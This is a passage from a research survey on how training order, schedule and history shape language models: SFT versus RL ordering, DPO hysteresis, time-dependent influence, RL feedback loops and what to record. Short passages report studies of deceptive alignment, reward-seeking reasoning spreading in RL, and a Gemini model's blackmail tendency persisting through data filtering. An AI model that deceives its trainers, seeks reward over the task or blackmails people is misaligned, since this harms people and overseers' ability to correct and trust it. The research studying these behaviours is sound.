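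### Supervised fine-tuning before or after reinforcement learning

In post-training, supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can strengthen good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that without supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on code and agent tasks can hardly proceed, because the base model rarely writes valid code or tool calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before fine-tuning, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finds that the usual order typically gives the highest reported performance when a reliable reward is available.

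Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both orders in *SRFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
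| Reinforcement learning, then supervised fine-tuning | 37.4 |

In the last row, supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning scored 10 points lower than supervised fine-tuning alone, which scored about 47. The reinforcement learning seems to have interfered with the fine-tuning that followed. Simple recency can't explain the drop, because the model should still have scored about 47 if the second stage had merely overwritten the first. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model raised the score only to 38.3.

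Fu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of adaptability. After reinforcement learning, the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on a few options. Fine-tuning then suddenly spread them out while performance dropped sharply, and progress stalled after about 90 steps. This explanation is plausible, but they report only one score for each order. The two runs also can't have used the same data, because in reinforcement learning each model trains on its own answers.

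Preference training on a fixed set of answer pairs avoids that problem. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, in both orders on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. But DPO measures changes relative to a reference model, and the two orders used different references, so the objective changed along with the order.

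Their comparison of separate and interleaved stages is more useful. A judge preferred Llama 3 8B's answers to reference answers 57 to 66% of the time when the two kinds of training came one after the other, and 86 to 88% of the time when each step used one of the two at random. Scores on a general knowledge test were similar or slightly higher with random alternation. Fernando and colleagues also prove that for some data, training in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best compromise however long each stage lasts, while random alternation approaches it.

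Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also compared both orders of DPO and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. When one group's answers made up most of the data in the final stage, models that ended with DPO exaggerated that majority more than models that ended with GRPO. However, the earlier stages used balanced data, so changing the order also changed which method was used on the skewed data. The difference may come from that method, regardless of order.

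A further experiment shows why a model's final opinions don't fully describe it. The table covers versions of Llama 3.1 8B that went through three stages and ended up favoring Democratic answers. It shows how many of those answers switched to Republican ones under two kinds of pressure.

| Preference after the first stage | A prompt ordering the switch | Fine-tuning on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|
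| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had started out Republican were the hardest to change with the prompt but the easiest to change with fine-tuning. Their first-stage training still affected how they responded after later stages had reversed the opinions it taught. These models differed in their datasets as well as their histories, so this is an effect of earlier content and not of order alone.

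### A claim of hysteresis in preference training

In physics, hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past conditions as well as its present ones. Iron, for example, can stay magnetized after the magnet is removed. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports something similar in DPO, which has a setting called β that controls the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the reference model. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, while Fernando and colleagues describe β as a penalty for moving away from the reference, which would make a higher value a restraint. The comparison with hysteresis doesn't depend on which description is right.

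Pollanen trained Mistral-7B in two ways, with five seeds each. One used 200 steps with β at 0.01, and the other used 200 steps with β at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The scores below measure how much more probable correct answers are than incorrect ones under the model, on a logarithmic scale.

| Test | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
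| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a high β does damage that lowering β afterwards does not repair. But the two-stage path also had twice as many steps, so any harm could come from the extra preference training, whatever the β. In Pollanen's main series of runs, 200 steps at 0.02 alone gave a logic score of −0.02. The two-stage path ended below that, which would be surprising if the higher β had done all the damage. However, this comparison uses only a single run at 0.02, and scores vary a lot between seeds.

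The tests are also very small, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. Logic scores fell for all five seeds, but a rank-based significance test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. A 400-step run with β fixed at 0.01 would separate the effect of the path from that of the extra training.

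## Is the dataset the right unit?

Unlearning methods that ignore order rely on the assumption that a model's behavior depends only on which examples it saw and how often. Betker makes a similar claim from experience, without an argument. The natural argument for it starts from the loss:

1. The training objective depends only on the dataset.
2. Training finds parameters that are nearly the best possible for that objective.
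3. All the nearly best parameters that training can find lead to the same behavior.
4. Therefore, the dataset fixes the model's behavior.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any experiment that contradicts it must break at least one of them.

Within a single phase of pretraining, the objective depends only on the dataset, because the loss is an average over examples, which is the same in any order. But a model that goes through several phases has no single objective. Preference optimization measures changes against a reference model produced by earlier phases, so its objective depends on the model's history. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the average reward for the model's own answers, and no fixed set of examples defines it.

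The claim that training finds nearly the best parameters is doubtful for large models. They see most of their text only once, and training stops when the budget runs out. In the one-parameter example, the two orders gave different final values because training stopped while the steps were still large. Catastrophic forgetting also leaves a model far from the best parameters for its earlier data. Stopping early may not matter, though, if every run stops at a similar point, and language models of quite different designs do go through much the same stages.

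The weakest premise is that all good solutions behave alike. In the modular addition experiment, two models trained on the same pairs, but one memorized them and the other learned to add. Language models with equal accuracy but different seeds give different answers, and two models that were about equally good at predicting music forgot it at different rates. The premise holds better when the data allows few different solutions. In the experiment with incomplete tables, training history stopped mattering once the networks saw enough of the cells. The premise also holds fairly well for average scores on familiar inputs, which is all the mildest reading of Betker's claim requires.

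### High and low path dependence

AI alignment researchers have debated how much a model's behavior depends on the course of its training. Under high path dependence, small changes to training can greatly change how the finished model acts in unfamiliar situations. Features that the model learns early tend to last, because once they work well there is little pressure to learn alternatives. Under low path dependence, later training replaces what the model learned first, and all runs reach much the same solution.

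If path dependence is high, a developer can test a model halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect the result to hold for the finished model. If path dependence is low, a late reorganization of the network could invalidate the result. High path dependence would also mean that two laboratories using roughly the same method might get models that behave differently.

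Early intervention matters more under high path dependence because its effects persist and influence what the model learns next. Under low path dependence, later training would erase those effects, so a developer would do better to study which solutions training favors in general, such as simple ones. Even when early changes affect the result, developers may not be able to control it. For example, changing one weight at the start of training can send an image classifier into a different valley of the loss, but nobody can choose which one.

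Participants in the debate cited existing results on both sides. Language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, components that help continue repeated sequences, at about the same point in training. This suggests that the models follow a common path. The evidence for path dependence included the large differences between BERT fine-tuning runs and a finding that pretraining can make a model less able to learn from later data. One participant doubted that the question has a single answer for all kinds of training. Low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input.

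Another participant would bet that most current networks have basically no path dependence, since repeated runs give similar results. The reply described a small classifier that trained for 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. Its boundary between the classes differed from that of a network that never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. So a simple deliberate change can lead to a different result even when nearly all random runs give the same one. An outcome that occurs in one random run out of 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of selection to reach, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. The participant accepted that such a change was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters among ordinary runs.

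This disagreement about a word affects the claim about datasets, because a dataset can largely determine a model's accuracy under random shuffling without determining it under every order. A run of 1,000 batches has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. If only one in 10¹⁵ led to an unusual model, nobody would be likely to find one by testing any feasible number of random seeds, but about 10²⁵⁵² such orders would exist for someone to look for. Image classifiers' accuracy hardly varied between random seeds but fell sharply when an attacker rearranged whole batches.

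The researchers also disagreed about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. One analysis of how path dependence affects this risk assumed that each step lowers the loss on all the training data, and that training never moves between states with equal loss. A critic pointed out that the order of the data has no role under these assumptions. If every step uses all the data, the starting point and the data determine every step, so from the same start only different data could produce a different model.

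The criticism applies to much of the evidence that early training has lasting effects, including the experiment with AI dispatchers, because the models compared were trained on different datasets. The order of the data can affect the model only if each training step uses just part of the data, as in ordinary training.

### Influence depends on when an example was seen

Developers who want to know which examples caused a behavior estimate each example's influence, meaning how much the loss on some test text would change if training had left that example out. The usual estimate, called an influence function, needs only the finished model:

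influence = g_test · H⁻¹ g_example

Here g_test and g_example are the gradients of the loss on the test text and on the training example, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian of the training loss. Two copies of an example always get the same score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, argue that this makes the method unsuitable for language models. It assumes that order makes no difference, which is true if the loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence. They ask instead what would happen if training had skipped the example at the one step where it appeared and then continued with the same batches. For plain gradient descent with T steps, numbered from 0, skipping an example at step s changes the test loss by approximately

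η_s × g_test · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) × … × (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g_example

where I is the identity matrix, and g_example is now the gradient at step s. Each later step contributes one factor, using the same curvature that made two training steps fail to commute. With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each factor is 0.9. An example seen 20 steps before the last would have about 12% of the influence of an equally strong example in the last step.

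To check the approximation, Wang and colleagues retrained a small digit classifier many times, leaving out one example each time. Their scores ranked the examples in a similar order to retraining, but the influence function's ranking had little relation to the retraining order. They then computed scores for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the Pile. Influence was very high briefly at the start, dropped sharply, and then rose gradually until the end of training.

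Wang and colleagues divide each batch's influence by its learning rate, so their curve shows how much a step of a given size would matter at each point. The rise towards the end is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that updates made at a very low learning rate leave little behind. A developer who lets the learning rate fall to zero still gets little from the last examples.

An example's influence also depends on what comes after it. It drops most when later text is similar, for instance when many more passages on quantum computing follow an early one. The early passage then matters less because the model would have learned the same things from the later ones, not because it has forgotten the subject.

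Computing these scores takes a lot of storage. Even after compressing the information about each example to 1,024 numbers, Wang and colleagues needed 171 gigabytes for 1% of the Pile, so the full corpus would take about 17 terabytes. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and they checked it against retraining only on networks trained that way. Sweeney's score for predicting the better order relied on the same assumption and did badly with AdamW, so the language-model results should be treated with caution.

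Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use a definition that doesn't require any test text. They measure how much closer each step brings the parameters to where the run eventually ended:

contribution = (distance to the final parameters before the step)² − (distance after it)²

If the final parameters are 10 units away, a step of length 1 straight towards them contributes 100 − 81 = 19, the drop in squared distance. A step of the same length at right angles contributes 100 − 101 = −1. Nishida and colleagues then divide each step's contribution among its examples.

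They applied this to 18 runs from the Pythia and PolyPythias collections. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8 to 10% did. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and computing contributed relatively more later. These runs trained on a randomly shuffled corpus, so the shift reflects changes in the model, not in the mix of text it received.

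Nishida and colleagues read this as support for saving mathematics and code until late in pretraining, but the support is indirect, because a model can move towards its final parameters without improving. When they measured influence on the loss for particular subjects instead, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. The results for early training are also the least certain. To save computation, they treated all the steps between two saved checkpoints as if each had started from the first checkpoint. In a small model, the resulting estimates correlated with exact values at only about 0.6 early in training, compared with 0.95 late.

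Nishida and colleagues also report that changing the data order affected these patterns somewhat more than changing the starting weights. This comparison relies on the mislabeled PolyPythias runs. The runs that were supposed to have different starting weights had nearly identical ones, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how much starting weights matter.

On both measures, identical examples can have different influence at different points in the same run. A developer who wants to know what an example did to a model therefore needs to know when the model saw it.

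### When the model writes its own training data

Pretraining examples exist before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning each update changes the answers the model will produce and train on next. One participant in the path-dependence debate expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

Reinforcement learning was once a small final adjustment, but Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that it now uses more computation than pretraining on balance, much of it to generate answers. Lambert's example is Beam, a model that pretrained on 6,144 graphics processors for just under four weeks. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors followed, in which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

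An urn that starts with one red and one blue ball shows how such feedback can work. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back along with another of the same color. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. The final mixture depends on how many balls of each color were drawn, not on their order, so the dataset of draws does determine the result. But nobody could have known that dataset in advance, because each draw changed the odds of the next.

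The starting state matters too. An urn that begins with 50 balls of each color usually stays within a few points of an even split over the same number of draws. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, wants to know how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it becomes. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects like the urn's in a simple model of reinforcement learning.

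Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread even if the scoring rule ignores it. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can recognize from the answer alone,

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

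Suppose a model opens half its answers with a greeting, regardless of whether they are correct. In a sample of eight answers, three of the four correct ones and one of the four wrong ones happen to contain a greeting. If an update makes each correct answer 1.5 times as probable and each wrong one half as probable, the weight of greetings among the eight rises from 50% to 62.5%. This increase equals the covariance, 0.125. If one correct answer and three wrong ones had contained greetings instead, the weight would have fallen to 37.5%. Most of these chance changes cancel out over many prompts, but those that don't can affect the answers the model trains on next.

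Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts could include a user's suggested answer, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Over 100 updates, the estimated covariances closely matched the change in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

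Because the equation is an identity, the match mainly shows that samples estimate it well. Computing ω requires the model from both before and after the update, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. It still shows why the prompts and the scoring rule are not enough to predict the outcome, since the covariance depends on the answers the model currently gives.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait and not just its symptoms. The researchers also want these measurements to provide a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

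A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and then does it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided that the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be, and the boundary between where it comes to dominate and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The same prompts could therefore produce reward-seeking in one model and not in another, depending on how likely earlier training had made this reasoning.

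*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training runs can produce very different models when only chance differs between them. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model, and the 30 runs with each wording of the rating question saw the same prompts in the same order. Some of the finished models claimed to have feelings, some spoke like Party loyalists, and one introduced itself as the Guardian Angel of China.

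Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting the model choose its own reward removes almost everything that would keep the runs similar. Runs should vary much less when a scoring rule checks answers to mathematics problems. Even so, nobody could have used a list of the prompts and their order to predict which of the 60 models a run would produce.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning is quite predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the dominant part of the change in a model's parameters grows linearly during training, across 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating from early checkpoints sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But the first steps of a run can determine the direction of that linear change, so predicting the end of a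 run from its early checkpoints doesn't show that it can be predicted from the prompts.

### Three candidate units

If the dataset alone isn't enough, a developer could also record the order and schedule, or the whole training procedure, including the starting weights.

| Unit | What it can help predict | What it takes to record |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Average performance on familiar inputs under random shuffling | The examples and their repetitions |
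| Dataset, order and schedule | Recency effects, and where in a run good data helps most | Also each example's position, the learning rates and the phases |
| Whole procedure | Individual answers and responses to further training, mostly by repeating the run | Also the starting weights, software, hardware settings and any answers the model wrote in training |

The dataset has a practical advantage in that a developer can inspect it before spending anything on training, but inspection has limits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a Gemini model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of fine-tuning prompts, replacing the teacher model that wrote the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not. They don't yet know which features of the data carry such behavior through filtering.

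One of their hypotheses is subliminal learning, which Tang and colleagues found to be much stronger when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model. An effect like this depends on the data and the model together, so even a perfect description of the data would not be enough to predict it.

Recording the order of the training data along with the dataset takes little extra storage. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens take up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes each. They form about 146 million sequences, and storing a four-byte position for each sequence adds about 0.6 gigabytes, a thousandth as much. If the order came from a random shuffle, the seed and the exact software are enough to reproduce it. But developers have to check these records, because some of those for the Pythia and PolyPythias models were wrong.

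Order and schedule are also the easiest things for a developer to control, so a unit that includes them covers most of the practical decisions about when to introduce data. Knowing all of this still isn't enough to predict a model's answer to each question. Image classifiers trained on identical batches in the same order ended up very different when a single starting weight differed.

Even recording the starting weights may not be enough. When Tang and colleagues repeated a run with only the hardware changed, it diverged from the original, so the whole procedure has to include how the hardware does arithmetic. Even with a complete record, researchers would still need a theory to predict the model's behaviour from it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks because researchers lack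 a principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training history.

In reinforcement learning, the record of the data is complete only when the run ends. If each of Beam's 100 million attempts had 10,000 tokens, storing them at four bytes per token would take about 4 terabytes, which would cost very little compared with producing them. A log that also included the rewards and the order of the attempts would let a developer trace when a trait began to spread. It would not show what a second run on the same prompts would produce, because the second model would write different answers.
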